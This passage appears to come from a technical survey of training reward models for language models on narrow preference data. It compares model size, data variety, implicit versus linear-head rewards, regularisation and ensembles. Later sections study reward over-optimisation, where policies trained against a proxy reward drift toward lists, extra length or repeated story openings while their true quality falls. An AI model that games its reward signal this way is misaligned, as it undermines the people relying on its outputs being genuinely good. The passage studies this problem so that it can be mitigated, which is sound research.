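| Match to prompt, ID accuracy | 77.5 | 79.0 | 78.8 |
| Match to prompt, OOD accuracy | 58.5 | 63.5 | 65.3 |
| Match to prompt, OOD margin | 0.33 | 0.92 | 0.71 |

As model size increased from 1 to 8 billion parameters, OOD accuracy rose by 3.8 and 5.0 points on the two tasks, while ID accuracy rose by 2.2 and 1.5. From 8 to 14 billion, OOD accuracy rose by only 0.3 and 1.8 points, and the OOD margins shrank. Lian and colleagues suggest that the largest model was overfitting and needed more or broader data.

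That reading may be right, but the evidence for it is weak. OOD accuracy still rose slightly while the margin fell. The step from 8 to 14 billion parameters is also less than one doubling, whereas the step from 1 to 8 billion is three, so the gain per doubling on the prompt-matching task did not fall. The main comparison in the same paper also lists OOD accuracies of 80.1 and 60.3 for the 8-billion-parameter model, not 81.4 and 63.5. These discrepancies are larger than the gains from 8 to 14 billion parameters, so we can't tell from this experiment whether that increase in size helped.

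### Small models with better data

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) selected 26 million preference pairs from a pool of 40 million and used them to train reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Fein and colleagues later tested this family of models for bias. The table gives average scores on seven benchmarks, with three older models for comparison.

| Reward model | Parameters | Average score |
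|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Qwen3) | 0.6B | 70.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Qwen3) | 1.7B | 75.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Qwen3) | 4B | 77.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Qwen3) | 8B | 79.3 |
| Older Skywork model | 8B | 69.1 |
| Older Skywork model | 27B | 71.2 |
| INF-ORM | 70B | 73.8 |

The new model with 1.7 billion parameters beat the best older model, which has 70 billion and is about 40 times as large. The older model remained ahead on two of the seven benchmarks, by 4.8 points on RewardBench and 8.2 on RewardBench 2. The new models also used newer base models, so better preference data may not explain all of the improvement. Within the Qwen3 family, where the preference data are the same, larger models still scored higher, but the gain from each doubling in size fell from about 2.9 points at the small end to 1.5 at the large end.

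Liu and colleagues' method of choosing data is relevant to anyone with a narrow dataset because it concentrates new comparisons where the reward model is weak. In the first stage, they repeatedly tested the current model on pairs that people had carefully checked. For each pair the model got wrong, they retrieved eight similar pairs from the unverified pool. For each pair it got right with probability p, they retrieved 8(1 − p), rounded up, so a pair with p = 0.9 brought in only one. Language models then labelled the retrieved pairs, using similar human-labelled pairs as examples.

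Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, tested the value of variety more directly, though without a large distribution shift. They trained reward models to judge solutions to mathematics problems, varying the number of problems and the number of solutions to each. For example, 11,000 problems with 5 solutions each give as many training examples as 1,375 problems with 40 solutions each. For a given number of examples, more problems consistently led to better best-of-n selection, and the advantage was larger when choosing among 64 solutions than among 4.

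Hou and colleagues also compared reinforcement learning with 9- and 32-billion-parameter reward models trained on the same data. When it sampled four responses to each prompt, the 9-billion-parameter policy averaged 52.3 over five knowledge and reasoning benchmarks with the smaller reward model and 53.5 with the larger. On AlignBench, which tests general preferences instead of right answers, the smaller reward model produced the better policy. Hou and colleagues suggest that the larger one had fitted noise in the human labels. *WorldPM* also reports that increasing model size helped most on objective tests.

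### Comparing the returns

The next table puts the gains on shifted or external tests on one scale.

| Experiment | Sizes | Points per doubling | Same preference data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues, news summaries | 1.3B to 6.7B | 1.7 | yes |
| Wang and colleagues, 7,000 comparisons | 7B to 72B | 0.6 | yes |
| Wang and colleagues, 800,000 comparisons | 7B to 72B | 1.0 | yes |
| Lian and colleagues, two video tasks | 1B to 8B | 1.3 and 1.7 | yes |
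| Wu and colleagues, public image data | 1B to 26B | 2.5 | unclear |
| Liu and colleagues, seven benchmarks | 0.6B to 8B | 2.2 | yes |

These gains come from choosing a larger pre-trained model and can't be attributed to parameter count alone, because larger base models were usually pre-trained with more compute. The tests also differ in difficulty, so the rows are only roughly comparable.

Increasing model size brings the largest measured gains when the new inputs require knowledge that a small model lacks, such as whether a program works, and the comparisons already make clear that correctness is the criterion. The case for a larger model is strongest below about 8 billion parameters, where each doubling usually brings a larger gain, and for developers who already have at least 100,000 comparisons. With only a few thousand comparisons, going from 7 to 72 billion parameters still helped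 on average, but starting from a model trained on forum votes helped a 7-billion-parameter model about as much, and the smaller model costs much less to run.

Collecting more varied comparisons is better than using a larger reward model when the new inputs separate features that always went together in training. No experiment here compares variety and size directly on such a shift, but the GENIES results show no gain from size on average, and the added comparisons supply the missing information. Collecting more pairs from the same source has the weakest record on shifted data. Hou and colleagues' results favour collecting a few responses to new prompts over collecting more responses to old ones.

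How much cleaner labels help depends on the kind of error. Shen and colleagues reversed a random 30% of the training labels, and most of their reward models kept over 90% of their original accuracy on held-out pairs. Accuracy holds up because random reversals at this rate don't change which response is the majority choice. If people prefer response A with probability 0.9, reversing 30% of the labels lowers its share of the recorded choices to 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66, and a model that learns this probability still ranks the pair correctly. But the score difference falls from 2.2 to 0.66, which matters if the size of the reward affects later training.

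The 7-billion-parameter base model kept a smaller share of its accuracy than the 350-million and 1-billion ones on all four datasets. With HH-RLHF it kept 79%, compared with 89% and 90%. Larger models may fit more of the noise. The difference may also come from the measure, since a model that starts out more accurate can lose more accuracy before it reaches chance. A version of the 7-billion-parameter model that its developers had already tuned for chat kept 93%.

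Systematic errors are harder to fix than random ones. If raters consistently reward length, more labels from them won't cancel the error, and the money is better spent on changing how they judge. Lian and colleagues had five people label the same videos in two ways. Raw agreement was 77% when they passed or failed one video at a time and 55% when they chose between two. Pass/fail agreement was also higher after a correction for chance. Careful labelling may also reduce the number of labels needed. In the *WorldPM* experiments, the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 75.8 after training on 7,000 comparisons from trained annotators and 76.7 after training on 100,000 from UltraFeedback, whose labels come from an AI model. The prompts also differed, so this comparison is only suggestive.

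A developer who doesn't know which problem they have can start with a model of about 7 billion parameters and a few hundred labelled pairs from each kind of new input. The correlation of 0.90 in GENIES suggests that the inputs this model fails on will mostly be hard for a 30-billion-parameter model too. If the failures are pairs where a longer or more agreeable answer scores higher than a better one, the next step is to collect comparisons that separate those features. If the small model can't distinguish a correct proof from an incorrect one, the first thing to try is a larger base model.

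## Training a large reward model on narrow preference data

Many solutions fit a small preference dataset, so a developer's training choices affect how a large reward model ranks new responses. These choices include how the model computes its score, which parameters training can change, and how many models score each response. On some out-of-distribution tests, one of these choices had a larger effect on accuracy than doubling the model's size usually does.

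### Scores from hidden states or from token probabilities

A language model first converts the text so far into a list of numbers called a hidden state. It multiplies the hidden state by a matrix with one row for each token in its vocabulary, which gives the probability of each possible next token. The usual reward model replaces this matrix with a linear head, a single list of weights. Its score is the inner product of those weights with the hidden state at the end of the response. DPO keeps the matrix and computes its implicit reward from the probabilities of the response's tokens.

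In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024), Lin, Seto and colleagues trained linear-head and implicit reward models on three preference datasets, using base models with 2 and 7 billion parameters. The linear head was more accurate in only 52% of experiments on held-out pairs from the same dataset, but in more than 90% on other datasets. Across five out-of-distribution settings, the implicit reward lost 3% accuracy on average and 7% at most. After two further rounds of training on the models' judgements, a policy's win rate against GPT-4 rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with the linear head, but only to 11.1% with the implicit reward.

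*Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) traces the gap to the implicit reward's reliance on particular tokens. Suppose every response is a single token, "yes" beats "no" in training, and the hidden states stay fixed. The factor that makes the probabilities add up to 1 cancels when we subtract the log-probability of "no" from that of "yes", so training changes only the matrix rows for those two tokens. If the model later has to rank "sure" against "nope", it gives them equal rewards because their rows have not changed. A linear head applies the same weights to every response's hidden state, so training raises the score of any response whose hidden state is more like that of "yes" than that of "no". It can therefore rank "sure" correctly if the base model represents "sure" and "yes" similarly.

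In this example, the reward model with more trainable parameters generalises worse. With 4,096 hidden dimensions and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the matrix has 524 million weights, compared with 4,096 in the linear head. The extra weights do not help with new wordings because each row of the matrix corresponds to one token.

For longer responses, training an implicit reward model on a preferred answer can even lower the reward of a paraphrase, since raising the probability of one token lowers that of others that would fit in the same place. Razin and colleagues tested this with statements that a language model could agree or disagree with. They trained implicit reward models and reward models with a linear head to prefer four ways of agreeing over four ways of disagreeing. Both kinds ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the models with a linear head were still right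 every time, while the implicit ones were right only 2% of the time.

They then trained six base models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on ordinary preference data. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

| Training data | Test | Linear head | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (chat) | Same distribution | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| UltraFeedback (chat) | Paraphrased or translated responses | 66.5 | 60.2 |
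| UltraFeedback (chat) | Mathematics and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| RewardMATH | Same distribution | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| RewardMATH | Mathematics from another benchmark | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

The linear head is clearly better when the wording changes, but the implicit reward was 10 points better when models trained on chat judged mathematics and code. Razin and colleagues do not establish why. During reinforcement learning on familiar prompts, the wording of the responses changes more than their subject, which favours the linear head. For a reward model that will judge a new subject, both are worth testing.

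Razin and colleagues prove that an implicit reward model can learn to recognise good responses without learning to write them, contrary to an earlier explanation for the gap. A model can score every correct answer above every incorrect one by a margin δ while its probability of writing a correct answer grows by a factor of at most e^(δ/β). With δ = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the factor is about 148, so a correct answer that had a one-in-a-trillion chance would still have a chance of at most about 148 in a trillion. They also trained a 1-billion-parameter model to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. Its implicit reward was 99.3% accurate on new networks, yet the model never produced a correct route.

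### Writing a judgement before scoring

A generative reward model outputs its judgment as text. The simplest version, like the image reward models in *RewardDance*, uses the probability of a "yes" as the score. Razin and colleagues found that their main conclusions about linear heads also hold for this version.

Other reward models write out their reasoning before giving a score. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) argues that ordinary reward models, which cannot reason, tend to learn shortcuts such as rewarding detail or politeness on every prompt. A model that writes out its reasoning could instead base its score on the particular response, for example by finding the wrong step in a proof.

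A verdict in words can be too coarse to separate two similar responses, so some newer designs add a numerical score. In *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (2026), one language model writes the reasoning. A second model, which starts as a copy of the first with a new head, reads the prompt, the responses and the reasoning, and scores the responses. The second model roughly doubles the number of parameters. Writing the reasoning also takes many steps, whereas an ordinary reward model needs only one pass over the response.

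*Think, then Score* (2026) applies a similar design to video. Its model, DeScore, had the best accuracy on most of the benchmarks, both in and out of distribution, and could give different scores to videos that purely generative models scored identically. The scoring part could have learned to rely on the written reasoning and ignore the video, so the developers used random masking early in training to make it use both. The competing models were complete systems, so differences in their data or base models may explain part of DeScore's lead.

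### Keeping the pre-trained features

A new reward head starts with random weights. For a linear head, the training signal that reaches the hidden states is proportional to those weights, so early training pushes the features of the training responses in arbitrary directions. The head learns to use the changed features, but inputs unlike the training data may not have changed in the same way. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, limit this distortion by keeping the original language-model head alongside the reward head and training both with

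loss = (1 − α) · preference loss + α · text loss

The text loss falls as the language-model head gives the preferred response a higher probability. Both heads use the same hidden states, so reducing this loss favours preserving the features needed for writing text. A small weight α is enough, and Yang and colleagues usually set it to 0.01.

This loss comes from asking how to train a reward model against a policy that seeks high scores. Under some assumptions, the answer is the preference loss plus two text losses computed from that policy. The final method replaces the policy with a separate language-model head, so the derivation only motivates the method, and the evidence for it comes from experiments.

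The next table gives accuracy for a base model with 2 billion parameters. The ID test uses held-out pairs from the training collection, and the OOD test is HHH-Alignment, which covers helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness.

| Comparisons | Test | Frozen base model | Ordinary training | With text loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | ID | 62.2 | 66.1 | 69.0 |
| 8,000 | OOD | 68.8 | 65.1 | 71.9 |
| 40,000 | ID | 63.9 | 68.8 | 71.5 |
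| 40,000 | OOD | 68.6 | 70.3 | 78.7 |
| 400,000 | ID | 63.8 | 72.1 | 73.2 |
| 400,000 | OOD | 66.4 | 73.4 | 79.8 |

The text loss helped in every row, and more out of distribution than in distribution. The gains were smaller on a second OOD test, MT-Bench, between 2 and 4 points. The method needs no extra data. General pre-training text worked about as well for the text loss with 400,000 comparisons but less well with 40,000.

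Regularisation may matter more for larger models. With 40,000 comparisons and ordinary training, replacing the 2-billion-parameter Gemma with the 7-billion-parameter Mistral raised the average RewardBench score from 64.5 to 68.2. With the text loss as a regulariser, the same change raised it from 69.5 to 78.3. The two base models come from different developers, so size may not be the only cause. The regularised Mistral also did better than an ordinary one trained on ten times as many comparisons, which scored 76.3. Most of Mistral's improvement from regularisation came from reasoning questions, where its score rose from 57.9 to 82.5. Mistral probably already had features useful for judging these answers, and ordinary training on the smaller dataset did not use them well.

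### How many parameters training changes

Freezing the base model and training only the head leaves the pre-trained features unchanged. With 8,000 comparisons, this did better than ordinary training on HHH-Alignment and about equally well on MT-Bench, but it was 4 points worse in distribution. With more data, the frozen model hardly improved, and ordinary training overtook it on both shifted tests. Freezing is therefore mainly an option for very small datasets, and even there the text loss did better.

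Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a compromise that keeps each chosen weight matrix W fixed and trains only two thin matrices, B and A, whose product BA is added to W. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million weights. At rank 32, which Yang and colleagues used, B and A together have 262,144, or 1.6% as many. BA responds to only 32 directions of the layer's input, so an input perpendicular to all of them produces the same output from the layer as before training.

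LoRA and freezing the base model both greatly reduce the number of trained parameters, but the reward model may still be over-parameterised. With LoRA, one pair of thin matrices has more than six parameters for each of 40,000 comparisons, and a large model has many pairs. With the base model frozen, a two-layer head like the one Yang and colleagues use still has about 2.1 million weights on 2,048 features, or about 260 for each of 8,000 comparisons. A linear head on the same features has only 2,048 weights and generally could not fit 8,000 noisy labels exactly.

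A developer therefore chooses both the size of the base model, which affects which features are available, and the size of the trained part, which affects how closely the model can fit the labels. The measured gains from larger reward models came from larger base models, so a developer can seek those gains without training every weight.

LoRA alone is not enough to keep the features intact. Yang and colleagues already used LoRA in the ordinary models they trained on 40,000 comparisons, and adding the text loss still raised the HHH-Alignment score by 8.4 points. They tested only one LoRA rank, so their results do not show how many parameters are best to train on narrow data. The text loss also seems to work when all the weights are trained. An 8-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 87.0 on RewardBench, compared with 84.7 for an existing reward model with the same base model and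 preference data.

### Combining several reward models

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, fine-tuned five copies of a base model on the same comparisons. Only the random seed differed, which changed the head's initial weights and the order of the data. They tried three ways of combining the five scores:

- the average
- the lowest score
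- the average minus λ times the variance

Suppose the five models score response A at 2, 2, 2, 2 and 7, and all score response B at 2.8. A has the higher average, 3 to 2.8, because of one model's high score. B has the higher minimum, 2.8 to 2. B also scores higher under the third method with λ = 0.5, because A's variance of 4 reduces its score to 1. If all five models had scored A at 7, A would have scored higher under every method.

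The last two methods require the models' scores to have a common zero point, which comparisons do not provide. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, therefore added a small penalty during training that keeps the sum of the two scores in each pair close to zero.

Coste and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges. By its scores, best-of-n selection with an ensemble of reward models did up to about 30% better than with a single one, and up to about 75% better when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. Ensembles helped at every model size they tested, from 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and four or five models were usually enough.

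Eisenstein and colleagues asked whether ensemble members should also differ in their pre-training. They pre-trained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each one five times. The resulting 25 reward models of each size were almost equally accurate in distribution, with a standard deviation of at most 0.8 points on summaries.

The models' scores differed much more on responses selected for high scores. When a 3-billion-parameter reward model chose the best of 64 summaries, its average score for the chosen summaries was 2.88. The average was 2.63 for reward models from the same pre-training run and 2.35 for those from other runs. Models from the same run therefore shared about half of the 0.53-point gap between the selecting model's score and the score from other runs. At the two smaller model sizes, they shared about 70% of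 the gap. Averaging models that differ only in their fine-tuning seed cannot remove this shared part.

Reward models fine-tuned from the same pre-training run start with the same features. Where the preference comparisons do not determine the ranking, the models extrapolate from those features and tend to make the same mistakes. The theorem that ensembling resembles widening assumes that each ensemble member has its own random first layer. An ensemble built from different pre-training runs is closer to meeting that assumption than one built from different fine-tuning seeds.

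### Several small models or one larger one

Eisenstein and colleagues' results also allow a comparison between single reward models and ensembles of similar total size. The table shows the percentage of cases in which a response chosen by the reward model or ensemble beat one from the original policy. A larger reward model judged the responses, and the ensembles used the average of their members' scores.

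| Reward model | Total parameters | Summaries | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five of 220M, different pre-training | 1.1B | 72.1 | 75.2 |
| One of 770M | 0.8B | 79.2 | 75.9 |
| Five of 770M, same pre-training | 3.9B | 81.4 | 77.6 |
| Five of 770M, different pre-training | 3.9B | 85.0 | 79.2 |
| One of 3B | 3B | 85.3 | 77.9 |
| Five of 3B, different pre-training | 15B | 90.0 | 81.6 |

An ensemble of five 770-million-parameter models from different runs did about as well as one 3-billion-parameter model. Five models from the same run did worse than the larger model, and five of the smallest models did worse than one 770-million-parameter model. This roughly agrees with the random feature theory, in which splitting a fixed number of parameters among several models brings no gain and may reduce accuracy somewhat. An ensemble of the largest models still did better than one of them, so an ensemble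 can add to the benefit of size when the budget allows both.

The judge was trained on the same comparisons as the models it assessed, so it may share some of their errors. When Eisenstein and colleagues instead used the language model PaLM 2 as the judge for the largest model size, ensembles still did better than single models. However, the two kinds of ensemble did not differ significantly in best-of-n selection on dialogue.

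Coste and colleagues argue that an ensemble takes less compute than a larger model because the larger model needs its own pre-training. That argument does not apply to a developer who can download a larger base model. Yang and colleagues report about 30 GPU-hours to train a 2-billion-parameter reward model on 40,000 comparisons and about 94 for one with 7 billion. Three small models therefore take about as much compute to train as one large one. On RewardBench, the average of three 2-billion-parameter models scored 65.2 and a single 7-billion-parameter model scored 68.2, although the base models were again from different developers. A single 2-billion-parameter model trained with the text loss scored 69.5.

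Ensemble members that use LoRA can share one copy of the base weights, but *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) notes that even these ensembles add memory and computation. Pre-training several models takes far more computation. Using base models from different companies might give similar variety with little extra computation, but Eisenstein and colleagues did not test this.

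### Errors that every member shares

Even when the members of an ensemble came from different pre-training runs, they shared errors. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a dialogue policy against such an ensemble, the share of answers written as lists rose to about 50%. Lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses in the human comparisons. The labels therefore gave no obvious reason to reward lists, yet three of the five members pushed the policy just as far towards them. The five pre-training runs used the same architecture and text collection, which may have given the models similar features.

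People slightly favoured longer summaries of Reddit posts, and the ensemble doubled the length of both the policy's summaries and the longest passage they copied from the post. When the reward was for factual accuracy, the summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers, because a summary with fewer specific claims is harder to contradict. The individual reward models in the ensemble produced the same changes, so penalising disagreement between them would do little to prevent these changes.

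### Learning from several preference distributions

All the methods so far can work with a single preference dataset. In *Generalizing Reward Modeling for Out-of-Distribution Preference Learning*, Jia (2024) uses several, such as comparisons from different online forums, to train one reward model that should also work on a new dataset. This is a form of meta-learning, which trains a model to adapt to many tasks.

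Each round of training has two stages. The first takes example responses from one forum and fine-tunes a policy on them, giving each example the weight

e^(r/β)

where r is its score from the reward model. At β = 2, an example with a score of 2 counts 2.7 times as much as one with a score of 0. The second stage tests whether the resulting policy gives preferred responses a higher probability than rejected ones, and adjusts the reward model to improve this result. The reward model therefore learns to give scores that produce good policies on many forums. For a new forum, the developer needs example responses but no comparisons.

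Jia tested the method with an 11-billion-parameter model and LoRA on 18 subject areas of Reddit, holding out three at a time. GPT-4 compared the policies' answers with the answers that Reddit users had preferred. The method's policies won 67% of the time, averaged over the held-out areas. Standard reinforcement learning won 60%, with a reward model trained on all the same comparisons and a policy fine-tuned on examples from the new area. DPO won 57%, and fine-tuning without any preferences won 55%.

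The advantage over standard reinforcement learning is substantial, but it reflects changes to both the reward model and the way the policy is trained. Jia also proves that the training procedure approaches a stationary point, up to a remaining error term. The proof assumes that the policy's loss is strongly convex, which is not true of neural networks in general, and it does not guarantee accuracy on a new distribution.

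The method takes a lot of computation because each reward model update requires 50 to 200 policy updates, and the exact gradient has to account for all of them. The method also needs the variety that narrow preference data lack. A developer with one dataset could divide it by topic or by group of raters, but the reward model would train only on differences that the dataset already contains.

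## Limiting how hard the reward model is optimised

Selecting responses for high scores shifts the reward model's inputs towards responses it scores wrongly, and the favourable theorems do not cover this shift. A developer can limit the damage by optimising less or by collecting new comparisons as the policy changes.

### Perturbations chosen by an adversary

In the extreme case, an adversary knows the model and picks the worst change to each input, up to some length a. Hao and Zhang (2024), in *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*, study this case for the minimum-norm interpolator in linear regression. The adversary moves the input along the fitted coefficients, so the error is at least a² times their sum of squares. Up to a constant, that sum is at least

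nσ² / (total variance of the weak directions)

where n is the number of training examples and σ² the variance of the label noise. Hao and Zhang assume enough noise for this expression to grow without limit as n grows. The adversarial error then grows without limit too, even though the ordinary excess risk goes to zero.

In one of their examples, the i-th direction has variance i^(−(1 + 1/√n)) and the noise has variance n^(−1/4). Ignoring constants, increasing n from 10,000 to 100 million cuts the noise part of the ordinary error from 0.002 to 0.000002 but raises the lower bound on the adversarial error from 10a² to 100a².

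In the earlier linear example, with 100 training inputs in 10,000 dimensions, a shift along the fitted noise changed the prediction a hundred times as much as a random shift of the same length. An adversary can build such a shift by adding the training inputs whose labels were too high and subtracting those whose labels were too low. Each of the 100 fitted label errors then changes the prediction about ten times as much as under a random shift, and the changes all have the same sign instead of mostly cancelling, which accounts for another factor of ten. The shift lines up with the noisy combination of training inputs, even though those inputs are nearly perpendicular to one another.

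This sensitivity comes from fitting noise. With clean labels, the sum of the interpolator's squared coefficients is no larger than the true rule's, so the interpolator is robust if the true rule is. A ridge penalty does not generally solve the problem. Hao and Zhang prove that if the variances and the true coefficients decline slowly enough, no ridge penalty gives both a low adversarial error and an ordinary error that falls about as fast as the interpolator's.

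Training on perturbed examples may help. Chen, Cao and Gu (2021) prove in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification* that linear classifiers trained this way can fit noisy labels and still come close to the lowest possible ordinary and adversarial error, if the perturbations are moderate. Hao and Zhang consider this result consistent with their own because it requires low label noise.

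Hao and Zhang's theorem is about fitting more noisy examples, although Hao and colleagues cite their work as showing that over-parameterisation makes models more vulnerable. With n fixed, adding weak directions increases the total variance of those directions and so lowers the bound above. Hao and Zhang prove a similar bound for wide two-layer networks that stay close to their starting weights, and width does not appear in that bound. However, Hao and Zhang also cite experiments in which networks with more capacity were less robust, so extra parameters may do harm that the theorem does not explain.

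### Where a policy in training lies

A policy in training is a weaker opponent. It mostly makes some of its existing responses more likely, and it learns only from their scores. Selecting for a high score also selects for real quality, not just for error. If the score is true quality plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed, the expected gain in quality is the gain in score multiplied by

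variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

Suppose the true quality of responses and the reward model's error are independent and normally distributed, with variances of 1 and 0.5. Responses that score 3 points above average are then 2 points better on average. Stronger optimisation always improves expected quality, but by less than it raises the score.

Reward model errors are more dangerous when extreme ones are common. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) analyses policies trained with a penalty on the KL divergence of the new policy π from the original policy π₀, which is the average of log(π/π₀) over the new policy's responses. If the reward model's error is independent of true quality and extreme errors are rare enough (a light-tailed distribution), true quality can rise without limit. If extreme errors are more common (a heavy-tailed distribution), some policies get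 arbitrarily high scores while their true quality stays about the same as the original policy's.

Errors can also grow as responses move away from the training data, for example if the reward model keeps rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping. True quality can then rise at first and fall later.

### The curves of Gao and colleagues

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) were the first to measure this rise and fall systematically, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold model, as the ground truth. In each of 100,000 pairs of responses, they marked the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these pairs, then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy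 and tracked the policy's gold score.

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the original one, whose gold score they set to zero. The gold score followed

best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β·log d)

where α and β depend on the proxy. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, with n now the number of responses. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results up to n = 1,000, then confirmed that it predicted results up to n = 60,000.

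The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gold score is α²/(4β). In the experiments, β fell smoothly as the proxies grew. Take invented values for two proxies, with α equal to 1 for both and β equal to 0.25 for the smaller and 0.2 for the larger. The gold score then peaks at 1 when d = 2 for the smaller proxy, and at 1.25 when d = 2.5 for the larger.

| Responses (n) | KL divergence | Gold score, smaller proxy | Gold score, larger proxy |
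|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| 1,407 | 6.25 | 0.94 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 0.66 | 1.16 |

The gold score peaks at 147 responses with the smaller proxy and at 1,407 with the larger, where it is a quarter higher. With 16 responses the two scores differ by only 0.09, so the larger proxy helps most when a developer optimises hard. With both proxies, the gold score eventually falls as the number of responses increases.

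In reinforcement learning the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1). Gao and colleagues could use the same α for every proxy size, so the gain from a larger proxy came entirely from a lower β. If α/β rises from 4 to 5, the best d becomes 2.7 times as large.

These smooth curves are averages over many prompts. When a user asked "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the response with the highest proxy score out of 10 was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The highest-scoring response out of 100 was a confused description of a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34.

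With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Beyond that, more comparisons raised the gold score, and larger proxies generally improved faster. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons did not raise the gold score, whereas training once on 8,000 raised it substantially. Gao and colleagues also found weak evidence that proxies with the same held-out loss withstand optimisation equally well, whatever their size. Extra parameters may therefore help mainly by making the proxy more accurate on held-out data.

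The experiment probably understates the problem for narrow preference data, because its prompts covered a broad range of instructions and the policy being optimised had generated the responses in the comparisons. The gold model also cannot reveal errors in the labels, such as a preference for answers that only look right.

The same kind of curve appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the over-optimisation formula from reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. Smaller models relied more on length, but correcting for length did not remove over-optimisation.

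### Larger reward models in newer experiments

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) tested generative reward models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on creative writing. Each reward model repeatedly compared two new stories from the policy, which then trained on the result with DPO. A 32-billion-parameter gold model trained on Reddit votes gave the policies Elo ratings. On the usual Elo scale, a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of comparisons.

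Among reward models that gave only a verdict, larger ones trained better policies. A 4-billion-parameter policy peaked at 1,488 points with a 4-billion-parameter reward model, 1,549 with an 8-billion one and 1,719 with a 14-billion one. Across all the matched runs, each doubling of the reward model's size went with a gain of about 136 points. The gain was 116 points for reward models that wrote out their reasoning first, though the 8-billion-parameter one did slightly better than the 14-billion one.

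Policies still over-optimised the larger reward models. They ended an average of 60 points below their peak with verdict-only reward models and 130 points below it with reasoning ones. The reasoning models had been more accurate on held-out pairs of human stories at every size, yet policies trained with them had the lower peak in seven of eight matched comparisons. The two kinds of reward model were also trained differently, so reasoning may not be the cause of these gaps. Extra training could also make a reward model more accurate but less useful. One version with 79.2% accuracy produced a better policy than a later version with 82.3%.

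The gold model may share the reward models' preferences, because it came from the same model family and they were trained on its labels. At the peak of one run, 94% of the policy's stories opened with the same line. When Raychev and colleagues asked a different language model to compare policies trained with the two kinds of reward model, those trained with the verdict-only kind won 42 of 80 comparisons, which is no clear advantage. They did not use this second judge to check whether size helped.

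The policy's size may also matter. Gao and colleagues found that policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence, although the larger one gained less. Hou and colleagues also report smaller gains for larger policies. Raychev and colleagues, however, found that with reasoning reward models, an 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at about step 130 of 460, a 4-billion one at about step 320, and the two smallest near the end. A stronger policy may exploit a reward model's weaknesses sooner.

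### A small average error is not enough

Suppose a reward model scores every response correctly except for one kind, which makes up 1 in 10,000 of the original policy's responses. These responses have a true reward of 0, but the model gives them 1, a higher score than any other response gets. Its mean squared error on the original policy's responses is 0.0001. If we sample 100 responses from that policy and keep the one the model scores highest, we get a bad response about 1% of the time. If we sample 10,000, we get one about 63% of the time.

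Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove a general version. Let ε² be the mean squared error on the original policy's responses, and let C measure how much more likely a good comparison policy makes its responses than the original policy does. With rewards between 0 and 1 and enough responses, best-of-n falls short of the comparison policy by at most about

C/n + √(n·ε²)

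ignoring constants and logarithms. The first term falls as n grows because a good response is more likely to be among the candidates. The second rises because the candidates include more of the rare responses that the model may badly overrate. At ε² = 0.0001, the second term is 0.1 for 100 responses and 1 for 10,000. Huang and colleagues also construct problems in which the loss really does grow this way.

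The best n is roughly proportional to ε^(−2/3), so if a larger reward model halved ε, a developer could use only about 1.6 times as many responses. Even this gain requires a smaller error on the original policy's responses to these prompts, and a low training error on narrow comparisons does not guarantee that.

Huang and colleagues propose a more cautious method than always taking the top response. It chooses at random among responses that score above a threshold, and limits how much more likely any response can become. With a suitable limit, its loss is at most of order √(C·ε²) however many responses it draws, and no method can guarantee a better order. On school mathematics problems, the accuracy of best-of-n rose and then fell as n grew, while that of the cautious method did not fall.

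*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) makes the reward model itself pessimistic, so that the policy can be trained without a KL penalty. Like the pessimistic method of Zhu and colleagues, it needs comparisons that cover the responses a good policy would give.

### Setting the limit from the comparisons

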